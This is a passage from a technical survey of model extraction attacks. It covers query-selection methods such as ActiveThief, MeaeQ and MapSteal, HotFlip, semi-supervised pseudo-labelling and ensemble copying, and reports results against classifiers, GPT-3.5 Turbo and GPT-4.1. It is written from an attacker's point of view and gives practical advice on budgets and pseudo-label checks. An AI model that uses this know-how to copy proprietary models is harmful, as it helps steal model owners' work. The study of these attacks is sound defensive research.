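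Some of the larger gaps may be due to chance. The IMDB copy trained on random sentences agreed with the victim less often at 20,000 queries (74.70%) than at 15,000 (78.79%), so results apparently vary by several points from run to run. The 7-point lead of uncertainty sampling at 20,000 queries is probably due partly to an unusually low result for random sampling.

The choice of pool mattered much more than the choice of sentences within it. When Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 strings of random words, agreement was 75.79% on MR, 53.23% on IMDB and 35.50% on AG News. The victim rarely assigned some categories to such strings, so the copy could not learn those categories. Random words worked far better against the BERT models in the previous section, where the copy started from a pretrained model, whereas here it had to learn even its word vectors from the victim's answers. Sending the entire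 Wikipedia pool raised agreement on the three datasets to 86.21%, 86.38% and 90.07%, only two to three and a half points more than the best copies trained on 30,000 queries.

An earlier, longer version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), reports that 30,000 actively chosen queries gave 2.11 times the agreement of random words, averaged over four text tasks. By the same calculation, 30,000 random Wikipedia sentences gave 1.94 times, so active learning accounts for little of the improvement.

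Selection helped most on the fourth task, which the published version omits. The victim sorted questions into six types. At 30,000 queries, agreement was 60.4% with random choice, 69.2% with uncertainty sampling and 71.8% with K-center. Selection may matter more when there are more categories and the pool contains few texts like the victim's usual inputs. Here the pool was drawn from Wikipedia, which contains few questions. The test set had only about 500 questions, so each figure is uncertain by a few points.

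An attacker also can't easily tell in advance which rule will work best. On AG News, uncertainty sampling worked best at 30,000 queries, but K-center worked best at 20,000. Aditya Shukla, who helped develop ActiveThief, concluded in the thesis *Model Extraction and Active Learning* that no single technique suits every dataset and budget.

### Why it is hard to move a sentence towards the decision boundary

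A classifier's decision boundary is where its answer changes from one category to another, and inputs close to it are informative for the same reason as the midpoints in the threshold example. For images, Pal and colleagues also tried a rule that looks for such inputs with DeepFool, an algorithm that finds a small change that alters a classifier's answer. For a two-category classifier whose answer is the sign of a score *f*(*x*), DeepFool repeatedly adds

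−*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖² · ∇*f*(*x*)

to the image until the sign flips. Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient of the score. The selection rule runs DeepFool on the copy for every image in the pool and sends the victim the original images that needed the smallest change. A combination of this rule with K-center came first in 8 of 15 image tests.

DeepFool needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts, but a token can only change into another token. An attacker could in principle measure the change in the copy's word vectors instead, since the victim never receives the altered input. Pal and colleagues considered adapting DeepFool to text non-trivial and left it out of their text experiments.

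HotFlip, a method by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), uses gradients to choose between whole tokens. It estimates how much the classifier's loss *J*, a measure of its error, would rise if token *b* replaced token *a* at position *i*:

∂*J*/∂*xᵢ*(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*xᵢ*(*a*).

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible replacement, without running the classifier on each one. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two tokens. That is reasonable for a tiny change to a pixel, but replacing a word is a large change.

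HotFlip caused errors on more than 90% of the items given to a news classifier that reads text character by character. When any wrong answer with a probability of at least 50% counted as a success, it changed about 4% of the characters on average. It did much worse on a sentiment classifier that reads whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and found 41 successful examples, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly.

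An extraction attacker does not need to preserve the meaning of a sentence, so the 2% figure probably overstates the difficulty. Still, Krishna and colleagues had "limited success" when they used HotFlip to search for queries near the boundary in their early experiments on BERT. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the method and how much from text itself.

### MeaeQ: relevant and varied queries

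Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate speech classifier, which gave one label up to 30 times as often as the other. At that ratio, 191 queries yield about six examples of the rarer label. A copy trained on 191 random sentences was right on exactly half of the test items in all ten runs, presumably because it gave every item the same label.

MeaeQ chooses all its queries before sending any. It first filters the pool for relevance with a zero-shot classifier, which sorts texts into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. Dai and colleagues used a version of BART, a pretrained model, fine-tuned on MNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses from the previous section. The premise is a Wikipedia sentence, and the hypothesis is a description of the victim's task, such as "This is a hate speech" or, for both film review tasks, "This is a movie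 review." MeaeQ keeps the sentence if the classifier gives a probability of at least 95% that the premise implies the hypothesis. For the hate speech task, the filter selected many sentences about racism and antisemitism.

The second step removes near-duplicates. MeaeQ uses the same classifier to turn each remaining sentence into a vector, then groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget. It sends the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster. Unlike ActiveThief's K-center, which compares the copy's predictions, MeaeQ compares the sentences themselves, so it can find varied queries before the attacker has a copy.

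Dai and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers that returned only hard labels, and also started each copy from BERT. The table shows average agreement and its standard deviation over ten runs.

| Victim and number of queries | Random | Uncertainty sampling | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 191 | 45.2% ± 0.0 | 53.2% ± 7.7 | 75.8% ± 4.5 |
| Hate speech, 574 | 47.7% ± 5.2 | 78.7% ± 6.4 | 81.0% ± 2.6 |
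| SST-2, 201 | 67.8% ± 7.7 | 74.1% ± 8.1 | 82.5% ± 3.6 |
| SST-2, 536 | 78.6% ± 8.0 | 82.8% ± 5.2 | 86.5% ± 1.5 |
| IMDB, 120 | 53.4% ± 3.8 | 56.3% ± 4.4 | 65.3% ± 9.1 |
| IMDB, 320 | 63.2% ± 8.0 | 72.6% ± 5.5 | 79.9% ± 2.0 |
| AG News, 360 | 75.9% ± 3.4 | 76.3% ± 7.4 | 81.9% ± 3.3 |
| AG News, 960 | 82.3% ± 3.0 | 84.0% ± 0.9 | 85.3% ± 1.8 |

MeaeQ had the highest average in every row, and its lead was largest on hate speech with the smallest budget. Uncertainty sampling came close to matching it on hate speech at 574 queries, perhaps because the copy had by then been trained on enough examples of both categories for its probabilities to be useful. On the two film review tasks, MeaeQ matched or beat the other methods with less than half as many queries.

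MeaeQ's advantage was small on AG News, where many Wikipedia sentences already resemble news. A second random baseline, which sent its sentences in several rounds, reached 81.1% there with 360 queries, less than a point below MeaeQ. Random choice may also have been at a disadvantage. Several of its sentences printed in the paper contain stray words, as in a song that "peaked at number imperial", apparently because the method replaces rare words with random ones.

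When Dai and colleagues removed the relevance filter, results on SST-2 got worse at every budget. Removing the clustering step hurt results mainly at small budgets. As the budget grows, the number of clusters approaches the number of sentences that passed the filter, until MeaeQ would send all of them. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend MeaeQ mainly for small budgets.

Random queries from text similar to the victim's usual inputs can work about as well as queries that MeaeQ selects from Wikipedia. In another experiment on the IMDB classifier, Dai and colleagues drew random queries from the training data of SST-2, which also consists of text from film reviews. With 120 queries, the copy reached 70.8% agreement, compared with 65.3% for MeaeQ. With 320 queries, it reached 76.5%, compared with 79.9% for MeaeQ.

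MeaeQ also worked when the victim was a chatbot. Dai and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label sentences as hateful or not, sent it about 1,531 sentences and trained copies based on RoBERTa-large. The best of ten copies agreed with the victim on 85.4% of test items with MeaeQ, 76.6% with uncertainty sampling and 59.8% with random choice. These are the best runs, so an attacker should expect somewhat lower agreement. The victim only chose between two labels, and Dai and colleagues did not test translation or other tasks in which the victim writes text.

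### Choosing questions for a language model

Recent work on choosing queries has turned to language models that give open-ended answers. These models have no short list of categories to cover, so the attacker must decide which subjects to ask about. *Let Them Steal* (2026) divides a model's knowledge into a part that improves the copy on the attacker's task and a part that makes little or no difference. For example, questions about grammar are essential if the attacker wants a grammar checker but of little use if the attacker wants a medical assistant.

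A copy's mistakes can be a misleading guide to which questions an attacker should send next. *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) reworded 179 medical questions that a model had answered incorrectly. The model then answered 129 of them correctly, so most of the errors did not reflect a stable gap in its knowledge.

MapSteal therefore does not use the copy while it collects answers. It begins with a set of questions in one field, such as medicine. In each query, it asks the victim for an answer, an explanation and suggestions for what to ask next. Each suggestion specifies a subject, an aspect of it, any special circumstances, the information sought and the kind of decision it would support. A question about diagnosing multiple sclerosis might lead to one about multiple sclerosis during pregnancy. The program discards duplicates and always continues with the starting question that has had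 the fewest follow-ups, so that one subject does not use up the budget.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the victim and collected 500 questions and answers to train open Qwen3.5 models. They compared MapSteal with EvoKD, which adapts its questions to the copy's weaknesses, and with QEDKS, which expands a few initial questions with templates and follow-ups. MapSteal had the highest average in 12 of 18 combinations of model size and test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, mean accuracy on three medical tests was 45.2% before training, 46.0% with EvoKD, 47.8% with QEDKS and 48.9% with MapSteal. EvoKD sometimes lowered scores. For example, the smallest model's score on one cybersecurity test fell from 79.5% to 71.0%, with large differences between runs.

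The main comparison in *MapSteal* has no copy trained on 500 randomly chosen questions, so it does not show how much the selection contributed. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tests this more directly by comparing QEDKS with SeqKD, an attack that takes questions from a fixed pool without any selection. Both train the copy directly on the victim's answers. With 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the smaller Llama copy averaged 61.1% on six tests with SeqKD and 59.1% with QEDKS. The copies' answers to open-ended questions were about equally similar to the victim's, with scores of 0.337 and 0.349 (higher means closer).

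The fixed pool had an advantage because it included questions from the same collections as five of the six tests, though not the test questions themselves. As with film reviews, unselected queries did well when they came from a suitable source. QEDKS did not catch up as the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000. The accuracy of its copy fell, while that of the SeqKD copy stayed about the same. At 10,000 queries, however, the SeqKD copy's answers became much less similar to the victim's, while the QEDKS copy's answers stayed as close as before.

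## Learning from data that was never sent: semi-supervised extraction

Active learning selects which texts an attacker sends, but the rest of the pool usually goes unused. In the ActiveThief example from the previous section, about 79,000 of the 89,000 sentences are never sent. Semi-supervised training also uses these unsent sentences by having the copy label them, and the attacker pays nothing for these pseudo-labels.

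Unlabelled examples can help train the copy because they show which inputs resemble each other, even though the copy has learned the task only from the victim's answers. If the victim labels one review in a group of similar reviews as positive, the others are probably positive too.

The abbreviation "SSL" can mean either semi-supervised or self-supervised learning. Self-supervised training, such as BERT's pretraining, needs no task labels because the model can learn by predicting hidden parts of its input. Semi-supervised training needs at least a few labels, which in an extraction attack come from the victim. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses "SSL" for semi-supervised methods, while *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) use it for self-supervised ones.

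### Pseudo-labels and consistency training

In the simplest method, the attacker trains the copy on the victim's answers and then runs it on the unsent examples. If the copy's highest probability for an example reaches a threshold, such as 95%, the attacker treats the top category as a hard label and trains the copy on the example with that label. The attacker ignores the other examples for now.

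*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined this with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to different versions of an input. It makes two versions of each unlabelled picture, one flipped or shifted slightly and the other strongly distorted. If the model is confident about the first, its answer becomes the label for the second.

An attacker using FixMatch would minimise a loss with two parts:

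*L*ₛ = (1/*B*) Σ *H*(*v*(*x*), *c*(α(*x*)))

*L*ᵤ = (1/(μ*B*)) Σ **1**[max *c*(α(*u*)) ≥ τ] · *H*(*ŷ*(*u*), *c*(*A*(*u*)))

total loss = *L*ₛ + λ*L*ᵤ

The first part covers *B* examples *x* that the attacker sent, and the second covers μ*B* examples *u* that it didn't send. As before, *v* is the victim's answer and *c* is the copy's list of probabilities. *H* is the cross-entropy, α is a light alteration and *A* is a heavy one. The pseudo-label *ŷ*(*u*) is the copy's top category for the lightly altered example. The bracket equals 1 if the copy's confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, and used seven unlabelled examples for every labelled one.

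Suppose the copy rates the light version of a review 97% positive and the heavy version 60% positive. The review passes the threshold and adds −ln(0.60) = 0.51 to the sum in *L*ᵤ, so training pushes the 60% upwards. A review whose light version gets 90% adds nothing. Few examples pass early in training, but more pass as the copy becomes more confident, which gives the second part of the loss more influence.

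The heavy alterations greatly improve accuracy. With 250 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, pseudo-labels alone gave an accuracy of 50.2%, while FixMatch gave 94.9%. The labels in that test came from the dataset, not from a victim model.

### Image experiments

Jagielski and colleagues applied the idea to extraction using *MixMatch* (2019), an earlier method related to FixMatch. MixMatch makes several altered versions of each unlabelled picture and combines the model's predictions for them into one confident guess. It then blends pairs of examples and their labels, as *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes. The victim models classified house numbers (SVHN) with 97.4% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.8%. The table gives the copy's accuracy, with its agreement with the victim in brackets.

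| Victim and training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, sent images only | 79.3% (79.5%) | 89.5% (89.9%) | 94.3% (94.7%) |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.8% (96.4%) | 96.9% (97.5%) | 97.1% (97.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, sent images only | 53.4% (53.6%) | 73.5% (74.0%) | 86.5% (87.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.0% (88.8%) | 90.6% (91.4%) | 93.3% (94.0%) |

On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, 250 queries with MixMatch produced a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. But the attacker started with all of the victim's training images (73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) and lacked only the labels, an advantage few real attackers would have.

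In a larger experiment, the victim had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker queried it with about 130,000 public photographs. The attacker also trained the copy to predict how far each unsent photograph had been rotated, a self-supervised task. This raised the larger of two copies' agreement with the victim on the top five categories from 86.4% to 88.2%. The smaller copy gained about half a percentage point.

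Proxy data makes the method less reliable. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They sent the model 5,000 of 15,800 frames from a separate set of videos and received hard labels. A copy trained on the sent frames alone had an accuracy of 66.4% and agreed with the victim on 71.3% of test images. Using FixMatch to train on the unsent frames as well reduced accuracy to 65.6% and agreement to 66.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 122 images, which would mean that the copy classified one fewer image correctly and agreed with the victim on six fewer.

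*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) had more success with unrelated photographs. It blanks out random parts of each unsent picture several times, then averages the copy's predictions to get a pseudo-label. The attack improved on earlier ones by up to 8.3 percentage points, but part of the gain came from a second technique that sends partly erased pictures to the victim.

### MExMI and its test on text

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *MExMI*, combined extraction with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Models often respond differently to examples they were trained on, for instance with more confidence. MExMI adds three steps to ActiveThief:

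1. Before each round of queries, a filter removes examples from the pool that probably weren't in the victim's training data. It judges them by the copy's responses, so this step uses no queries.
2. After the victim answers, examples that probably were in its training data count five times as much as the others when the attacker trains the copy.
3. After the last query, the attacker searches the pool for more of the victim's likely training data and adds it, unlabelled, in a final semi-supervised stage. This stage uses MixMatch for images and consistency training for text.

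The victim model for text was a convolutional network trained on AG News. The attacker's pool held 50,000 of the victim's own training texts and 100,000 texts from DBpedia, a dataset based on Wikipedia. The attacker could send 30,000 texts, or 16,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test. The table shows agreement with the victim, averaged over five trials.

| Victim and selection rule | ActiveThief | With steps 1 and 2 | With all three steps |
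|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, uncertainty | 81.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| AG News, K-center | 85.0% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, uncertainty | 84.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, K-center | 86.3% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 82.9% | 90.1% | 94.1% |

The semi-supervised stage added 3.3 to 3.9 points on images but only 0.6 and 1.2 on text. These gains also depended on an unusually good pool, a third of which was the victim's training data. When Xiao and colleagues removed all such data from the image pool, ActiveThief reached 76.3%, the first two steps raised this to 77.4%, and the third to 79.1%. They report no such test for text.

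But an attacker may not need the exact training examples. In a separate test of ActiveThief, the victim model was trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training images. The copy agreed with the victim 92.3% of the time when the pool contained those images and 90.3% when it contained the other half. MExMI's filters may therefore help mainly by separating suitable examples from unsuitable ones.

Xiao and colleagues intended the final stage to improve accuracy rather than agreement with the victim. *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods* (Xiao, 2025) repeats the warning that semi-supervised training can make a copy's answers less like the victim's. Agreement rose anyway, probably because the copies came closer to the victim's high accuracy.

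The AG News experiment appears to be the only published test of semi-supervised extraction on text as of late 2026. The copy had the same convolutional architecture as the victim, so it is unclear whether the final stage would help a copy that starts from BERT. There seems to be no such test on speech. Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification*, enlarged their pool with synthetic speech, but they relied on 3 million queries. The best evidence for text and speech therefore comes from ordinary semi-supervised learning, where the labels come from the dataset.

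### Altering text without changing its label

A mirror image of a cat still shows a cat, but deleting "not" from a review can reverse its meaning. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, offer a simple model of why this matters. Imagine a link between two examples whenever an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the label and are always reversible, all examples in a linked group have the same label, and one labelled example reveals it for the whole group. After *m* random labelled examples, the probability that the label of a new example is still unknown is

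Σ *Pᵢ*(1 − *Pᵢ*)*ᵐ*,

where *Pᵢ* is the share of examples in group *i*. With two equally large groups, ten labels leave a probability of 0.1%. With twenty, they leave 60%. More varied alterations link more examples and so reduce the number of groups. But an alteration that changes the label links two groups that should be separate, and can spread the wrong label from one to the other.

Xie and colleagues altered text in two ways. The first, back-translation, translates a text into French and back, choosing words with some randomness so that the paraphrases vary. The second replaces words that reveal little about the topic and keeps those that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection. In a news item about the economy, it would tend to keep "inflation" and replace "also".

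With 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, consistency training raised the accuracy of BERT-base from 81.6% to 94.6%. BERT-large scored 88.3% with the 20 labelled reviews alone. Further self-supervised training on unlabelled reviews raised its accuracy to 93.5%, and adding consistency training raised it to 95.8%. An attacker with a large pool of suitable text could use it for both kinds of training.

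None of these results directly measures how often an alteration preserves the label. Xie and colleagues assume that it does, and the accuracy gains show only that it does so often enough to be useful. Precise paraphrasing may not be essential. On a five-star rating task with 2,500 labels, a model without pretraining scored 49.2% with no alterations, 56.6% with randomly replaced words and 58.7% with back-translation.

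Other researchers limit the damage differently. *PseudoReasoner* (2022) replaces words with a probability of only 0.1 to preserve the sentence's meaning. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) tests picking replacements from the ten words BERT considers most likely in that position. This produces more natural sentences, but it can reverse their meaning, because "good" and "bad" often fit in the same position.

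In an extraction attack, the alteration also has to preserve the victim's answer, which can change even when the meaning doesn't. As an earlier section described, a few well-placed typing errors can make a BERT classifier change its answer. Consistency training could make the copy more stable than the victim, which might improve the copy's accuracy but reduce its agreement with the victim. An attacker could check this by sending a few hundred texts in both original and altered form and counting how often the victim's answer changes.

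### Altering speech

A common way to alter speech is to blank out a band of frequencies or a short stretch of time in the spectrogram. Whether the label stays correct depends on the task. A brief gap leaves plenty of the speaker's voice, but it may remove the consonant that distinguishes "go" from "no". Changing the pitch would leave the word intact but might make the speaker sound like someone else.

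As with text, the evidence that altering an input preserves its label is indirect. Wang and colleagues tested semi-supervised methods on models pretrained on text or audio. The table shows accuracy on film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and short spoken commands.

| Task and number of labels | Labelled examples only | Pseudo-labels alone | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 20 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 91.8% |
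| IMDB, 100 | 86.5% | 78.6% | 92.6% |
| AG News, 40 | 85.0% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| AG News, 200 | 87.0% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Spoken commands, 50 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| Spoken commands, 100 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 97.6% |

With 100 labels, FixMatch brought the speech model close to the 97.8% it reached when all the training recordings were labeled. The model takes the waveform directly, so this result is not evidence about masking spectrograms. Most of the other audio tasks involved music or everyday sounds.

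Wang and colleagues left MixMatch out of their text and audio tests because blending inputs of different lengths harmed the model. Yet in *Comparison of semi-supervised deep learning algorithms for audio classification* (2021), MixMatch gave the best result on spoken commands, reaching 96.8% accuracy with a tenth of the labels. Blending probably works better there because the recordings are all about a second long.

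### How confident mistakes spread

Pseudo-labelling alone did worse than using no unlabelled data in 7 of Wang and colleagues' 10 text settings and 5 of their 9 audio settings. FixMatch did worse only once, on AG News with 40 labels, where accuracy fell by almost eight points. The likely cause is that the model assigned high confidence to wrong labels and then trained on them.

Suppose an attacker sends 200 texts to a hate speech classifier, which labels 160 "acceptable" and 40 "hateful". Another 1,000 texts remain unsent, and the victim would label 200 of these hateful. The copy has seen few hateful texts and leans towards "acceptable". It is at least 95% confident about 700 of the unsent texts:

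| Victim's answer, if asked | Copy's pseudo-label "acceptable" | Copy's pseudo-label "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 600 | 0 |
| Hateful | 90 | 10 |

Of the 700 pseudo-labels, 610 (87%) match the victim's labels. But the copy's training data now contains 90 hateful texts with the wrong label and only 50 with the right one, including the 40 labeled by the victim. If all examples are weighted equally, further training will make the copy more likely to call hateful texts acceptable, and more of them will pass the threshold with the wrong label. Raising the threshold helps only if the copy is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

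One remedy is to adjust the pseudo-labels so that each category appears about as often as expected. AdaMatch, which does this, scored 87.1% on AG News with 40 labels, two points above the model that used no unlabelled data. The topics in AG News are equally common, but an attacker would have to estimate the proportions from the victim's answers to random queries.

Raj and colleagues' attack on the ultrasound model, QueryWise, takes pseudo-labels from two other models. One is a fixed copy trained only on the victim's answers. The other is a "teacher" whose parameters are a slow-moving average of those of the copy in training:

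θ(teacher) ← 0.999 · θ(teacher) + 0.001 · θ(copy).

This update happens after every small batch of examples, so a few bad pseudo-labels hardly affect the teacher. QueryWise also corrects for rare categories when it trains on the victim's answers. With random queries, it raised agreement from 71.3% to 74.6%, whereas FixMatch had lowered it. The gain was larger with K-center, from 68.9% to 80.3%. The fixed copy can still be wrong with high confidence, and QueryWise uses that copy's confidence to decide which unsent images to include.

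An attacker can also check some of the pseudo-labels by querying the victim. In the hate speech example, sending 50 random texts from the 690 that the copy labelled "acceptable" would reveal six or seven mistakes on average. The victim's answers would also provide correct labels for the kind of hateful text the copy had been missing.

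## Using several models at once: ensembles

An attacker can train several copies of one victim, or train one copy on the answers of several victims. Both approaches work because different models make different mistakes. Suppose three sentiment classifiers choose between "positive" and "negative", and each is right 85% of the time. Their majority vote is right 93.9% of the time if their errors are independent (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15), but only 85% of the time if they all make the same errors.

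Copies of a single victim all learn from the same answers, so combining them can cancel out mistakes that individual copies made during training, but not mistakes they learned from the victim. Services from different companies are trained on different data, so their errors should overlap less.

### Five copies that vote

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of each victim. The four victims were image classifiers built on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and returned only hard labels. One copy was also a ResNet-34. The others were AlexNet, DenseNet121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2, which differ in design and range from 5 million to 61 million parameters. All five started from public versions pretrained on ImageNet, whose 1.2 million photographs also served as the query pool.

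The attack follows the same loop as ActiveThief, with 3,000 queries for checking the copies and 2,700 in each of ten rounds. After the first round, the attacker picks the images about which the five copies are collectively least certain, a method called query-by-committee. The rationale, according to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), is that models tend to disagree about inputs that are ambiguous or unlike most of their training data.

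Jindal and colleagues tested two measures of uncertainty. Consensus entropy averages the members' probabilities and takes the entropy of the result:

*H*(consensus) = −Σ *p̄ⱼ* · ln *p̄ⱼ*, with *p̄ⱼ* = (1/5) Σ *pᵢⱼ*,

where *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that member *i* assigns to category *j*. Vote entropy uses only each member's top category:

*H*(vote) = −Σ (*nⱼ*/5) · ln(*nⱼ*/5),

where *nⱼ* is the number of members that choose category *j*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat instead of the bit. The two measures can rank the same inputs differently:

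| Members' probabilities for two categories | Consensus entropy (nats) | Vote entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All five (0.95, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0 |
| All five (0.55, 0.45) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Three (0.95, 0.05), two (0.05, 0.95) | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Three (0.51, 0.49), two (0.49, 0.51) | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Consensus entropy is high when individual members spread their probability across several categories or when their predictions conflict, whereas vote entropy is high only when their top categories differ, even if each leads by a narrow margin. Vote entropy is also coarse because five votes can split in only seven ways. A pool of 1.2 million images therefore contains many ties, and the attacker needs another rule to break them.

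After the last query, the attacker trains the copies on pseudo-labelled images from the rest of the pool. An image qualifies if all five members give it the same label with at least 90% confidence, and if no more than one of them changes its label after a slight alteration, such as mirroring. The attacker uses at most 100 such images per category.

### Results on images

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and CUBS-200 (200 species of bird). The victims scored 92.2%, 61.4%, 78.4% and 77.1%, respectively. The first four rows show single ResNet-34 copies, and the others show majority votes of five copies.

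| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| ActiveThief, uncertainty | 74.2% | 40.6% | 54.1% | 29.4% |
| ActiveThief, K-center | 74.2% | 42.3% | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| Black-Box Dissector | 80.5% | 14.3% | 61.4% | 36.3% |
| Consensus entropy | 81.9% | 48.6% | 62.8% | 38.8% |
| Consensus entropy, pseudo-labels | 82.5% | 50.1% | 60.8% | 39.3% |
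| Consensus entropy, pseudo-labels, K-center | 81.6% | 49.7% | 68.2% | 45.9% |
| Vote entropy | 82.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 33.3% |
| Vote entropy, pseudo-labels | 83.1% | 49.9% | 62.6% | 30.8% |

With consensus entropy, the ensemble beat random choice by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Vote entropy did even better on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 but slightly worse than random choice on the bird dataset. ActiveThief was a weak baseline, since it did worse than random choice in seven of its eight results.

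The pseudo-labels helped on both CIFAR datasets but lowered accuracy on Caltech-256 by about two points with either measure. Jindal and colleagues suspect that the copies were confident mainly about categories they had already seen often, and that training on more images from those categories made them forget the rarer ones, despite the limit of 100 images per category. Requiring five models to agree does not prevent the problem described in the previous section, because all five have learned from the same unbalanced set of answers.

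Adding K-center, which spreads the queries out, raised accuracy by 7.4 points on Caltech-256 and 6.6 points on the bird dataset, but slightly lowered it on the CIFAR datasets. Varied queries seem to matter most when there are hundreds of categories.

### Better queries or just more models?

The ensemble could have outperformed the single copies because it chose better queries or because it combined the votes of five models. The results for individual members help separate these explanations. The ResNet-34 member had the same design as the single copies but learned from the queries that the ensemble chose.

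| Copy and source of its queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 alone, random queries | 75.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-34 member, ensemble's queries | 74.2% | 43.8% | 59.4% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNet-B2 member, ensemble's queries | 87.6% | 50.3% | 65.8% | 36.3% |

The ensemble's queries changed the ResNet-34's accuracy by −1.4 to +2.5 points, even though each member's figure is the best accuracy it reached. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from voting and the other architectures. Jindal and colleagues did not test this directly by training the same five models on random queries.

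On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B2 alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the best ensemble, because weaker members, such as AlexNet at 63.9%, could outvote it. An attacker who had picked the strongest public model would have done better, as with the XLNet copy of a BERT model in an earlier section. The attacker could also use the 3,000 answers set aside for checking to find out which member to keep.

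The best member of an ensemble depends on what the attacker wants the copy for. In experiments by Jindal and colleagues, EfficientNet-B2 agreed with the CIFAR-10 victim on 87.1% of test images, more than any other member. But only 54.8% of the adversarial images made with it also fooled the victim, compared with 71.6% for DenseNet121 and 97.6% for ResNet-34. The researchers argue that EfficientNet-B2 is good at the task without being a true copy of the victim, a difference that ordinary test images did not reveal.

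In an earlier attack, *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) started two ResNet-18 copies from different random parameters and trained a third network to generate images on which they disagreed. The effect of voting is easier to isolate here because both copies have the same design. If they give different labels, at least one must differ from the victim, so the victim's answer is bound to correct at least one copy. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* relies on the same argument.

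Averaging the two copies added only 0.1 to 1.5 points to the accuracy of a single copy. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, the pair reached 62.0% and a single copy 60.6%, while the best previous attack of this kind had reached 43.6% with the same 10 million queries. Most of the improvement clearly came from training rather than averaging, though some of it may be due to other changes, such as training repeatedly on earlier queries. The method also generates images by adjusting pixels gradually, which an attacker can't do with tokens.

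Training extra copies takes more computing power but no extra queries. Training five models in each of ten rounds takes 50 training runs instead of ten. Between rounds, the five models must also label the remaining pool, which adds up to more than 50 million predictions. The finished ensemble has 105 million parameters, compared with 22 million for a ResNet-34, and must run five networks for every answer. These numbers are small by the standards of language models, but the extra computing power needed to train five copies instead of one grows with the size of the model.

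Jindal and colleagues expect their approach to work on text and speech as well. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of it on either.

### When disagreement marks a meaningless query

An experiment with question answering points the other way. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random choices made in training. Each scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. They then measured how closely the victims' answers matched each other, averaged over all pairs:

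| Type of question | Agreement among victims (F1) |
|---|---|
| SQuAD training questions | 96.9 |
| New SQuAD questions | 90.4 |
| Made-up questions about Wikipedia paragraphs | 53.0 |
| Made-up questions about random words | 41.2 |

Krishna and colleagues sorted a large pool of made-up questions by this agreement and trained copies on different parts of it. Copies trained on the highest-agreement questions consistently beat those trained on the same number of random or low-agreement questions. The gap between high and low agreement was especially large when the copies were trained on few questions.

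The volunteers who struggled with the made-up questions found the high-agreement ones somewhat clearer. Three people answered each set of 20 questions. On real SQuAD questions, two volunteers gave exactly the same answer 80% of the time. For Wikipedia paragraphs, the rate was 35% when all five victims agreed and 20% when no two victims' answers had a word in common. For random words, the rates were 20% and 5%. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest victims agree more on queries that resemble real ones.

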